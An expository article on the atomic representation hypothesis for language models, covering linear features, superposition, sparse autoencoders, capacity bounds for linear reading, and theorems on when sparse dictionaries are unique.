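# The Atomic Representation Hypothesis for Language Models

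## Representations, features and sparse autoencoders

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and much of text search, turn every text into long lists of numbers. A single number in a list usually means little to a person, but according to the atomic representation hypothesis, each list is a sum of a few simpler pieces that each stand for some property of the text. The pieces come from one stock shared by all texts. The fullest statement of the hypothesis is in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), which calls the pieces atomic features, or atoms. The hypothesis belongs to interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside neural networks in terms that people can follow.

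A language model splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains neurons, and each neuron computes one number, called its activation. The activations of a layer's d neurons form a vector of d numbers, which is a representation of the input x and is written f(x). Embedding models are built only to produce one vector for a whole text, so that a search engine can compare texts by comparing their vectors. These vectors, called text embeddings, are also representations. Peng and colleagues used two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2, which produces 3,072 numbers per text, and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which produces 4,096. Most earlier work in this area used activations from the inner layers of text-generating models. Findings about one kind of vector may not carry over to the other, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing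 inner layers next.

A good representation of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" should contain the information that the text is about tennis, mentions Novak Djokovic and Rafael Nadal, concerns a championship match and an event in England, and describes a decisive victory. Each of these properties is a feature. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define a feature as a function z_i that assigns a number to every text, such as the degree to which it is a question or is about dogs. Here a value of zero means that the property is absent. The number depends only on the text, so a feature in this sense can exist without any language model.

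The linear representation hypothesis connects features to vectors. In its basic form it says that

f(x) = z_1(x)a_1 + z_2(x)a_2 + ... + z_M(x)a_M

where M is the number of features and a_i is the direction of feature i, a fixed vector of d numbers along which the model writes that feature. Only the strengths change from text to text. With invented strengths, the headline's vector might be 0.9 times the tennis direction, plus 0.6 times the Djokovic direction, plus 0.6 times the Nadal direction, and so on for the other properties it has. The directions for cats and for algebraic geometry would get a strength of zero and drop out of the sum.

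Garg and colleagues distinguish adding features up from reading them back. They call a feature linearly accessible if a weighted sum of the numbers in f(x) returns its strength, up to a small error. The weights form a second vector, the probe, which need not equal the feature's direction. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the tennis direction is (1, 0) and the Djokovic direction is (0.6, 0.8). A text with tennis at strength 2 and Djokovic at strength 1 then has the representation (2.6, 0.8). Using the tennis direction as the probe gives 2.6, which is too high because the Djokovic feature contributes 0.6. The probe (1, −0.75) gives exactly 2 because it is perpendicular to the Djokovic direction, even though the tennis and Djokovic directions are not perpendicular to each other. The atomic hypothesis is weaker than linear accessibility, since it requires only that some function, possibly a complicated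 one, recover all the strengths from f(x).

There is a fair amount of evidence that something like this linear picture holds for many features. Researchers have used linear probes to read sentiment or the state of a board game from a model's activations. They have also changed what a model writes by pushing its activations along a chosen direction. Each of these results supports the linear picture for a particular feature, but together they do not establish that a complete list z_1 to z_M exists.

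### Why single neurons are poor units

Neurons are the most obvious candidates for the basic pieces, because the model computes with them and nobody has to search for them. But many neurons are polysemantic, which means they have no single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from Anthropic, describes one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. You can't tell from a high activation of this neuron alone which of the four is present.

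Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, that a model may have too few neurons for each property it represents to have its own. Neurons correspond to the coordinate axes of the representation space, and a space of d dimensions has only d axes. The superposition hypothesis holds that models represent more than d properties.

Bricken and colleagues tried to train models in which each neuron has a single meaning, but neurons still mixed meanings even when only one could be active at a time. They explain this with an example in which a model has one neuron, either on or off, and sees four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each followed by its own next word. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly on A and splits its probability evenly among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If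 the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Ordinary training minimises loss, so it favours the mixed neuron.

The case against neurons is still unsettled, however. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in a model's MLP layers (the blocks that transform each token's vector on its own) can describe a computation as sparsely as the learned features described below. On a test of subject–verb agreement, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. This is good evidence that neurons can be useful units for tracing how a model does a particular task. It is weaker evidence that each neuron has a consistent meaning across all texts, since a neuron that matters for grammar in one sentence may do something unrelated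 in another. The result also does not solve the counting problem.

### Sparsity and dictionaries

If neurons are not the right pieces, the pieces must be other directions. But once there are more directions than dimensions, the same vector has infinitely many decompositions. Sparsity makes the problem manageable by requiring that at most K of the M features are active on any one input, with K much smaller than M. This fits ordinary experience of language, since the tennis headline is about only a handful of the enormous number of things a text could be about.

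A dictionary is a set of directions together with a rule that determines how strongly each one is used for each input. Peng and colleagues compare this to an ordinary dictionary, in which the directions are the words and the rule acts as the definitions, since it determines which situations each word applies to. A dictionary's economy depends on both the number of words it contains (M) and the largest number it needs for any one situation (K). Reducing one tends to increase the other. A dictionary with a special word for "Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon" can describe that event very briefly, but it would need an immense number of such words to cover everything else. Removing the word for tennis would make the dictionary smaller, but describing the sport would then take more words.

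### How a sparse autoencoder works

Nobody knows a model's dictionary in advance, so researchers try to learn one from a large collection of representations. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds each representation from a few active units. In the top-k version, which Peng and colleagues use, one pass works as follows.

1. The encoder subtracts a fixed offset b from f(x) and multiplies the result by a matrix with m rows, one for each unit of the SAE. Each row works like a probe and yields one score. Negative scores become zero.
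2. The SAE keeps the k largest of the m scores and sets all the others to zero. The surviving scores are the activations of the learned features.
3. The decoder multiplies each surviving activation by that feature's direction, a vector of d numbers, adds the products up and adds the offset b back. The sum is the reconstruction.
4. The loss is the squared distance between the reconstruction and f(x). Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and the offset, over many millions of examples, so as to make this distance small.

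For the tennis headline, a well-trained SAE with k = 32 would ideally have one learned feature active for tennis, one for each player, and some others for the remaining content. No one supplies these labels, so a learned feature is at first only a number and a direction, and people work out what it represents by looking at the texts on which it is most active. This doesn't establish whether the feature corresponds to an atom.

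Finding the sparsest exact decomposition of a vector is computationally intractable in general, and slower algorithms approximate it better than an SAE's encoder does. Bricken and colleagues tried several of these algorithms but chose the SAE, partly because it scales to billions of examples. Their other reason was that a stronger algorithm might find features that the language model itself could not access, whereas an SAE has about the same computing power as one of the model's own layers.

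The top-k step replaced a penalty proportional to the sum of all activations. Earlier SAEs, including those of Bricken and colleagues, added this penalty to the loss and had no fixed limit on the number of active features. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI point out that the penalty shrinks every activation towards zero and that its weight needs tuning, while top-k lets the researcher set the sparsity directly. They also dealt with dead features, which are units that stop being active during training and then contribute nothing. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of units died in their experiments. To reduce this, they initialised the encoder better and added a loss term that trains dead units to reconstruct the remaining error. With both changes, 7% of units were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million units and reconstructed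 activations of GPT-4.

Before training an SAE, a researcher chooses the size m, which is the number of directions in the learned dictionary, and the sparsity k, which is the number of those directions the SAE may use on one input. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs at every power of two from 512 to 131,072, on about 90 million embeddings for each of the two models. They set k to 32 for sizes up to 4,096, to 64 for the next three sizes and to 128 for the largest two. At the largest size, about one learned feature in a thousand is active on a given text.

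Raising either k or the number of units generally improves an SAE's reconstruction, though real SAEs still lose information. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's original activations with the output of their 16-million-unit SAE, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Better reconstruction also doesn't mean that the features are closer to the model's basic units. As k approaches d, reconstructing the vector becomes trivial. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a direction for each possible vector, but it would reveal no structure. Because a small loss is a poor test of whether an SAE has found the basic units, researchers have looked for other tests, such as training several SAEs and checking whether they find the same features.

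### Matching the features of two SAEs

The features in an SAE come in no particular order, so feature 12 in one SAE has no special relation to feature 12 in another. Comparing features across SAEs requires a measure of similarity, and Peng and colleagues use two. The first is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two features' directions. It is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. The second is the Pearson correlation between the two features' activations over a large set of texts. It is close to 1 when both features activate strongly on the same texts and weakly or not at all on the rest.

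The cosine similarity between two features' directions can disagree with the correlation between their activations, because a direction describes what a feature adds to the reconstruction and the activations describe when it does so. Cosine similarity makes sense only within one representation space, so it cannot compare features from an SAE on 3,072-dimensional embeddings with features from one on 4,096-dimensional embeddings. Correlation can compare features across models if both models process the same texts, but its value depends on which texts those are.

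By default, Peng and colleagues count two features as a possible match when their similarity is at least 0.7. For directions, this means an angle of about 45 degrees or less. That is much closer than chance in 3,072 dimensions, where two random directions would typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. But 0.7 is still well short of identity, so matched features may differ somewhat in content.

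The last step is to pair features one to one, which prevents a single vague feature from counting as the match for dozens of others. If a "tennis" feature in a small SAE resembles both "tennis" and "Grand Slam finals" features in a larger one, it can be paired with only one of them, and that partner can't be paired with any other feature. The standard count is the largest number of pairs that can be formed this way. Peng and colleagues also report a stricter count, which includes a pair only if neither feature has any other partner above the threshold.

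### Where the word "atom" comes from

The terms "dictionary" and "atom" are older than language models. Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001) credit them to the signal-processing researchers Mallat and Zhang in *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, first published in 1998. There, a dictionary is a collection of simple waveforms, such as pure tones or short bumps, and each waveform is an atom. An engineer picks the dictionary by hand and then tries to write a given signal as a sparse combination of its atoms. Any element of any dictionary counts as an atom in this usage.

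The idea of learning the dictionary from data comes from another line of work. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field assumed that a natural image is a sum of a few elements from a large set. They searched for a set that kept both the reconstruction error and the number of strongly active elements low. Using patches of 16 by 16 pixels, they obtained 192 elements, most of them small, oriented, edge-like patterns similar to those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. They called these elements basis functions rather than atoms, but SAEs use much the same method.

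Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) brought the term "atom" to the study of language in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, which appeared in a journal in 2018. They studied word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector whatever its context. The word "tie" can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act, and they argued that its vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had, with more weight on the more common senses. A single vector can be split into such a sum in infinitely many ways, so they decomposed the vectors for all words together into about 2,000 shared directions, which they called "atoms of discourse", using only a few for each word. Because there were far fewer directions than words, each direction had to be used for many words. The one for clothing, for example, helped to build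 "shoe" and "jacket" as well as "tie".

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a language model's activations, training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. They asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact, but they did not take a side. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) proposed a formal definition of an atom for such models, the forerunner of the definition in Hu and colleagues. Under the 2026 hypothesis, models really are composed of features, and "atom" has a narrower meaning than it had for the engineers. An SAE of any size gives a dictionary, but its learned features are atoms only if they belong to the one dictionary from which the model's representations are really built.

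Under this hypothesis, a language model represents any text as a sum of a few features from one fixed set, each with its own direction. No other set that is as small and needs as few features per text would give the same representations.

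## How the hypothesis differs from the superposition hypothesis

The atomic hypothesis combines four claims, and a model could satisfy some of them without the others.

1. Each representation is a weighted sum of fixed directions (the linear representation hypothesis).
2. At most K of the M features are active on any one text, and K is small.
3. Some function recovers all the strengths from the vector f(x), so two texts with different strengths never have the same vector.
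4. The set of directions is the only economical one.

The superposition hypothesis is the claim that a model represents more features than it has dimensions (M exceeds d). It is separate from the claim of uniqueness, but the two are easy to confuse because Peng and colleagues rely on both. They consider only dictionaries with more directions than dimensions, reasoning that an embedding has a few thousand dimensions and there are many more concepts than that. They therefore assume superposition, and conclude uniqueness within their theory. A few small examples show that neither claim implies the other.

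### Superposition without uniqueness, and uniqueness without superposition

In all of these examples the strengths are zero or positive, as they are in the theory of Peng and colleagues.

Suppose a plane has the feature directions a_1 = (1, 0), a_2 = (0, 1) and a_3 = (1, 1)/√2, and up to two features can be active at once. This is superposition, because there are three features in two dimensions. But the vector (2, 1) equals both 2a_1 + a_2 and a_1 + √2 a_3, so you can't tell from the vector alone which two features the text had. The vectors also give no reason to count three features rather than two, since a_1 and a_2 alone can produce every vector in the example with at most two active features.

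The feature directions may not be unique even when the strengths can be read back. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, represent colours in a plane with three directions, for red, green and blue, at 120 degrees to each other. If all three can be active, a dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) gets the same vector as a salmon pink with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3). If at most two can be active, every vector has exactly one decomposition, because the plane divides into three wedges and each wedge belongs to one pair of colours. The directions are still not unique, because turning all three by 30 degrees gives three new wedges that also cover the plane, again with at most two active features.

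(b) Now take the four axes of four-dimensional space and add a fifth direction, (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, again with up to two features active. This is also superposition, but the strengths can be read back because any four of the five directions are linearly independent. If a vector had two different decompositions, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most four directions that equals zero, which independence rules out.

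The directions in (b) are also unique, as long as the texts use every pair of features in sufficiently varied proportions. The vectors then lie on ten flat sheets, one for each pair. Two sheets that share a feature meet along that feature's direction. Otherwise they meet only at zero. Any other set of five directions with two active would have to produce the same ten sheets, so its directions would have to be the lines where those sheets meet, which are the original five. Peng and colleagues prove a much more general theorem of this kind.

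If the two axes of a plane are the feature directions and only one feature is active at a time, every vector lies on one of the axes. No other pair of directions could represent these vectors with one active feature each, so this set of directions is unique. There is no superposition, because there are only two features in two dimensions.

(d) The two axes are the same, but both features can now be active at once. The vectors fill the whole quarter of the plane between the axes, and other pairs of directions can produce them. For example, (2, 1) is 3 times (0, 1) plus 2√2 times (1, −1)/√2. There is neither superposition nor uniqueness. The strengths can still be read back for either pair, and the only problem is that both pairs fit the vectors equally well. Since (c) and (d) have the same directions, the difference between them comes entirely from sparsity.

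### The toy networks of 2022

The idea that a network might store more features than it has dimensions is older than the experiments that made it well known. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), an Anthropic paper that first appeared in 2024, traces the idea to early studies of embeddings, including Arora and colleagues' work on word senses. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) then gave the first clear demonstration in a neural network.

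A space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. If a network uses nearly perpendicular directions for its features, the features interfere slightly. For example, a text about tennis may look a little as if it also mentioned Djokovic. This interference matters less when features are sparse, because few are active at once. An activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can also remove some of the errors. Elhage and colleagues suggested that a network with superposition might be noisily simulating a much larger network in which each feature has its own neuron.

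*Toy Models of Superposition* tested the superposition hypothesis on artificial data. Each input was a list of feature strengths, and each strength was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network multiplied the list by a matrix to compress it into fewer numbers, multiplied the result by the transpose of the same matrix, added an offset and applied ReLU. Training minimised the squared difference between the output and the original list, with more weight on features marked as important. The columns of the matrix were the feature directions, so they showed exactly which features the trained network stored and how.

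With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity:

- When the features were dense, the two most important got perpendicular directions and the network dropped the other three.
- When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the four most important formed two pairs, with the directions in each pair pointing opposite ways.
- When each feature was zero 90% of the time, all five got a direction, and the directions formed a pentagon.

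The same network without ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse they were.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case small enough to calculate by hand. Two features share one dimension, each is present with probability p, and their directions are +1 and −1. A text with only feature 1 has the representation 1, a text with only feature 2 has −1, and a text with neither has 0. Applying ReLU to the representation recovers feature 1, and applying it to the negative of the representation recovers feature 2. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and give 0, the same representation as a text with neither.

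If p is 0.05, both features are present in one text in 400, and the total expected squared error is 2p², or 0.005. If the network instead stored feature 1 perfectly and always treated feature 2 as absent, the error would be p, or 0.05. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. A purely linear reading can explain only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. This explains why superposition appeared in the networks with ReLU and not in the linear ones.

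These results are strong evidence that ordinary training can produce superposition. They do not show the exact recovery that the atomic hypothesis requires, because training rewarded only a small average error. In the pentagon, if each feature is independently zero 90% of the time, two or more features are active on about 8% of inputs, and a different pair of features could often produce the same vector as the active pair. Elhage and colleagues note that an arrangement can allow several reconstructions of the same vector when the features are not sparse enough. They also thought some of their geometric patterns might be peculiar to the toy networks, and said it was very unclear how far the results would generalise to real ones.

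### When superposition arises

Later work has studied larger toy networks and data closer to real text. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same kind of network on 10,000 equally common features, with about 50 active on an average input. Narrow networks stored one group of features well and hardly stored the rest, even though all the features were equally useful. Wider networks stored more features, and above a critical width they stored all of them.

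The explanation is that leaving a feature out adds a fixed amount of error, while storing it causes interference that shrinks as the network gets wider. Guo and colleagues calculate that the critical width is proportional to E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active. This expression is about 265 for their main experiment, but the theory doesn't determine the constant, of order one, that multiplies it. Even below the critical width, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions.

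Models give space to more common features first. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports the same pattern in toy networks with 1,000 features. It also finds that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, changes the amount of superposition.

A language model may drop many concepts altogether, so the number of concepts in the world doesn't settle whether it has more features than dimensions. M is the number of features the model stores, not the number of things people could write about. In these toy networks, M was still larger than d.

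Real features are also correlated, which changes how they share dimensions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a similar network on passages from Wikipedia, using the presence or absence of each of 10,000 common words as features. Words that often occur together got similar directions. The presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas", so the interference between them was useful. The twelve months formed a circle, with seasonal words near the months they go with. Clusters of related words were clear when the network compressed the data to 200 dimensions and weaker at 800. They came back when the researchers added weight decay.

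Prieto and colleagues explain the role of weight decay by comparing the total squared weight of two solutions. Storing each feature at full strength and using ReLU to remove the interference takes a total roughly equal to the number of features. Storing only the main patterns of co-occurrence takes a total roughly equal to the number of dimensions, which is much smaller. The second solution reconstructs the words in a passage well if they mostly follow those patterns.

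This kind of storage is superposition, with 10,000 features in a few hundred dimensions, but it works partly because the words appear in their usual combinations. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives "Christmas in July" as a combination that a model may need to recover without the help of familiar co-occurrences. The atomic hypothesis requires feature strengths to be recoverable for such texts too, and a network that does well on average may or may not meet that requirement.

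### How many features can fit

Mathematical results on capacity tell us how wide a representation has to be before all the strengths can be read back. The answer depends on how one is allowed to read them. Consider a dictionary with m directions, at most k of them active on any input. In compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, a classical result says that a width d of order

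k log(m/k)

is enough for exact recovery if the directions are suitable, and random directions usually are. The method is basis pursuit, which looks at all the lists of strengths that would produce the given vector and picks the one with the smallest total absolute value. For a fixed k, the number of features can grow exponentially with the width.

Basis pursuit is non-linear and solves a new optimisation problem for every input, whereas a single neuron in the next layer is only a linear probe before its activation function. Elhage and colleagues presented linear accessibility as a benefit of linear representation, on the grounds that a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature that has its own direction. Garg and colleagues show that linear accessibility needs considerably more dimensions than linear representation alone.

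Example (b) shows the difference, because its feature strengths can be recovered exactly, but not by linear probes. The fifth direction is half the sum of the four axes, so any linear probe that returns 1 on the first axis and 0 on the other three must return ½ on the fifth direction, even though feature 1 is absent there. Linear probes can't all be exact when m exceeds d and each feature can occur alone, so linear accessibility has to allow some error ε.

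In general, the probe b_i for feature i returns the sum of z_j(b_i · a_j) over all active features j. The term with j = i is the signal, and the rest is interference, like the 0.6 that the Djokovic feature added to the tennis reading. Several interference terms can add up to an error that matters, even if each one is small.

Garg and colleagues prove that a width of order k² log m is enough for linear reading. They choose every entry of every direction at random as either 1/√d or −1/√d and use each direction as its own probe. At this width, the dot product of any two different directions is very likely to be smaller than ε/k in absolute value. At most k features are active, with strengths between −1 and 1, so the total interference stays below ε.

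Their lower bound is harder, because it has to rule out every possible choice of directions and probes. It says that the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k), provided that k is small enough compared with m. The proof supposes that a smaller width works and derives a contradiction:

1. Put all the products b_i · a_j in a square table with m rows. The entries on the diagonal must be close to 1, since each probe has to detect its own feature. The table's rank, which is its number of independent rows, cannot exceed d.
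2. By a theorem of the mathematician Noga Alon, a table with ones on the diagonal and very small entries everywhere else must have a high rank. If d is too small, at least one pair of different features therefore interferes by more than ε/k.
3. One such pair does not make the total error too large. But the same argument applies to any group of about m/(4k) features, so every group of that size contains an interfering pair.
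4. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and connections, then implies that there are a great many interfering pairs. There are so many that at least one probe interferes with 2k other features.
5. At least k of those 2k features push the reading in the same direction. If a text has exactly those k features at full strength, the probe's reading is wrong by more than ε, which contradicts the assumption.

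For m = 1,000,000 features with at most k = 20 active, k log(m/k) is about 216 and k² log m is about 5,500, using natural logarithms. These numbers show how the required widths grow, but they are not actual widths because the results leave out constant factors. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the first number and quadruples the second.

Garg and colleagues also show that adding an offset and an activation function such as ReLU to the probe does not change the requirement much. This is consistent with the toy networks, in which ReLU made superposition possible, because the two results concern different goals. The toy networks were trained for a small average error on sparse inputs, where most of the benefit comes from the many inputs with few active features, whereas the lower bound applies to probes that must work for every combination of up to k features.

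Most combinations of active features are much easier to read linearly than the worst one. Vompa shows that for random directions and a given combination, linear reading works with high probability at a width of order k log m, because the interference terms have random signs and mostly cancel. If each of k terms has a size of about 1/√d, their sum is typically about √(k/d), but it reaches k/√d in the worst case, when they all have the same sign. For a million features with 20 active, an allowed error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula without noise gives a width of about 3,060, which happens to be close to the 3,072 dimensions of gemini-embedding-2.

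Ivanitskiy and colleagues find a similar gap for the simpler task of detecting which features are present. With ReLU and a suitable offset, their method can handle up to about d/log m active features if the combination is random, but only about √d if it must work for every combination. Real texts probably fall somewhere in between, because their combinations of features are neither random nor deliberately chosen to be the worst possible.

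### Representing a feature and reading it linearly

The atomic hypothesis allows any function to recover the strengths, while an SAE's encoder, which has one probe per learned feature, is mostly limited to what linear reading can do. Vompa points out that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can in principle carry out step-by-step non-linear recovery. A model might therefore store features so densely that an ordinary SAE cannot read them accurately. In that case, the atomic hypothesis could be true even if SAEs did badly at finding the atoms. This is only a possibility, not evidence that language models store features this way.

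Garg and colleagues also show that the directions of different features need not be nearly perpendicular, although people often say they must be. As with tennis and Djokovic, it is enough for each probe to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions. One can add the same long vector to a set of nearly perpendicular directions, so that they all point almost the same way, and add a different long vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to all the probes. Linear reading still works at a width of order k² log m, although the constant factor is larger. The directions have to be nearly perpendicular only if both they and the probes have lengths close to 1.

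So the angle between two directions doesn't reliably show whether a model can tell their features apart. For the atomic hypothesis, Peng and colleagues instead require that no combination of up to 2K directions nearly cancels, which they call the lower restricted isometry property. The colour example fails this condition because red, green and blue in equal amounts cancel completely, even though the three directions are as far apart as they can be in a plane. Example (b) meets the condition, since any combination of up to four directions keeps at least about 0.37 of the length it would have if the directions were perpendicular.

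### What evidence for superposition says about uniqueness

The capacity results give some support to the atomic hypothesis by showing that a dictionary with far more directions than dimensions can still be unique. Peng and colleagues note that, for a fixed K, random directions very probably satisfy the lower restricted isometry property once d is large enough compared with log M. This does not make uniqueness likely in a real model, since training might produce directions that are far from random.

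Superposition is harder to demonstrate in language models than in the toy networks. Finding neurons that respond to several features does not prove it. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features on perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Each neuron responds to both features, even though two dimensions have room for both without superposition. They also describe experiments by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons came to respond to several features by chance, because of their random starting weights, although the network had room to give every feature its own direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis.

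A more direct argument for superposition is based on the number of features that SAEs find. *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites the millions of interpretable features that researchers extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model with far fewer dimensions, as direct empirical evidence. The argument has some force, because random directions would be less likely to be interpretable. But the number of features depends on the SAE's size, which the researcher chooses. An SAE with a million working units will give a million directions whether or not the model has a million separate features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that these methods can find interpretable features even without superposition.

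There is also indirect evidence from how a model's error falls as the model gets wider. Shi and colleagues report that a theory based on strong superposition predicts that part of the error should be inversely proportional to the width (an exponent of 1). The 2025 study of neural scaling found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 in publicly available language models. This agrees fairly well with the prediction, but other mechanisms might produce a similar exponent. The study also treated individual tokens as the features. Because the tokens are known in advance, this evidence cannot help decide which directions inside a model are the basic ones.

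Capacity results have the same limitation. Basis pursuit recovers the strengths when the directions are known, but with a language model researchers have to find the directions too. Shi and colleagues treat these as separate problems, and example (d) shows why. In that example, the strengths can be read without error once someone has picked a pair of directions, but the vectors contain no information about which pair to pick.

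Elhage and colleagues had an informal version of the uniqueness claim in mind in 2022 when they remarked that "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem to be mixtures of features. The superposition hypothesis doesn't explain this difference. If a model has directions for cats and for cars, it also has a direction halfway between them, and a definition that counts any function of the text as a feature would count that direction too.

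The claim that M exceeds d therefore depends on knowing which features to count. Experimenters chose the features themselves in the toy network, but nobody has such a list for a language model. A different choice of directions could give a different total, as in example (a), where the same vectors fit either two features or three. Evidence for uniqueness would establish which features to count. If researchers found that a single economical set of directions accounted for a model's representations, and that set had more than d members, they would also have shown superposition.

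## Why a sparse decomposition can be unique

The atomic hypothesis involves two kinds of uniqueness. If the directions are known, each vector should have only one list of strengths, called its code. If only the vectors are known, only one set of directions should represent them all sparsely. The first kind takes a few lines of algebra to prove. The second is harder because a different set of directions could divide up every vector in a completely different way.

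### Unique strengths for known directions

Let A be the matrix whose columns are the M directions, so that f(x) = Az(x). When M exceeds d, some combinations of directions cancel to zero, and adding the coefficients of such a combination to a code changes the code but not the vector. A sparse code can still be unique if every such combination involves many directions, because the new code will then not be sparse.

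The spark of A is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them, with weights that are not all zero, sums to zero. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) gives a short proof that a code is the sparsest one for its vector if it has fewer active features than half the spark. The proof subtracts one code from another, as in the earlier example with five directions in four dimensions. If two codes z and z′, each with at most K active features, give the same vector, then A(z − z′) = 0. Since z − z′ has at most 2K non-zero entries, the codes must be the same if the spark is above 2K.

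The directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2 have a spark of 3, so codes are unique only if one feature is active at a time. This is why the vector (2, 1) had two codes in the earlier example. The four axes of four-dimensional space together with (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 have a spark of 5, so codes with up to two active features are unique.

The spark can't exceed d + 1, because any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent. Random directions reach this maximum with probability 1. In 3,072 dimensions, their spark is therefore 3,073, so a code with up to 1,536 active features is unique, however many directions there are.

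The spark only concerns exact cancellation, however. Two codes might give vectors that differ by so little that a tiny error would confuse them. Peng and colleagues therefore use the lower restricted isometry property, which requires a fixed positive number γ such that

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and each direction has length 1. Applying this to v = z − z′ shows that two codes can differ by at most 1/γ times the difference between their vectors. For the five directions in four dimensions, γ is about 0.37, so a change of 0.01 in the vector changes the code by at most about 0.027.

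Computing the spark directly means searching through all subsets of the columns. A quicker test uses the mutual coherence, the largest absolute cosine between two different directions. If the coherence is μ, the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. This bound can be far below the true spark. The five directions have a coherence of ½, so the bound guarantees only that their spark is at least 3. Hu and colleagues use a coherence condition in their definition of an atom.

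### Unique directions

For a language model, we don't know A in advance. The features can always be reordered, and a direction can always be made twice as long if its strengths are halved. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) defines a data set's sparse coding as unique if every other coding of the same size and sparsity differs from it only by this kind of reordering and rescaling.

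When each vector has one active feature, the vectors lie on m lines through zero. Any other set of m directions that represents each vector with one active feature must have one direction on each line, as in the earlier example of two axes.

When k features are active, the vectors that use the same k directions lie in a k-dimensional subspace instead of on a line. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved uniqueness in this case for data in which every set of k features occurs at least k + 1 times. They also assumed that the vectors have no accidental dependencies and put similar conditions on the alternative dictionary and its codes.

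Hillar and Sommer removed all conditions on the rival dictionary except those on its size and sparsity. Let N be the number of possible sets of k features out of m. In their construction, each set occurs in kN vectors, varied enough that any k of them span the subspace for that set. The rival also has only N sets of k directions, so at least k of these kN vectors must share one of its sets. The subspace spanned by those k vectors must therefore belong to both dictionaries. Comparing the subspaces for different sets then recovers the individual directions.

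For five features with two active at a time, N is 10. The theorem of Aharon and colleagues requires 30 vectors, and that of Hillar and Sommer requires 200. Hillar and Sommer also show that if the strengths are random, 30 vectors are enough with probability 1, still without conditions on the rival decomposition.

An experiment with natural images also fits the theory. Researchers used a random matrix to compress patches of 16 by 16 pixels to half as many numbers, then learned a sparse dictionary from the compressed patches alone. The learned directions looked like noise, but correlating the learned strengths with the original patches recovered the same edge-like patterns that researchers find by training on uncompressed images. The compression had preserved the strengths, so a learned direction may be correct even if it makes no sense to a person.

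These two theorems fix the size and sparsity of the rival in advance. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, relaxed this and several other restrictions:

- The vectors may contain noise. If the noise is small enough, the recovered directions have an error at most proportional to it.
- The rival may have somewhat more than m directions, in which case the theorem still guarantees that it contains some of the originals.
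- A variant of the theorem minimises the total number of active features over all the data, with no limit for each vector.
- The data need not contain every combination of k features. It is enough to have a regular collection of combinations, with every feature in equally many of them, in which the combinations that contain a given feature have no other feature in common.

The last change greatly reduces the number of combinations needed. A million features have about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ combinations of 20, but if the features are arranged in a circle, the million runs of 20 neighbours are enough. With that arrangement, a rival with 1,000 extra directions must still contain at least 981,000 of the originals.

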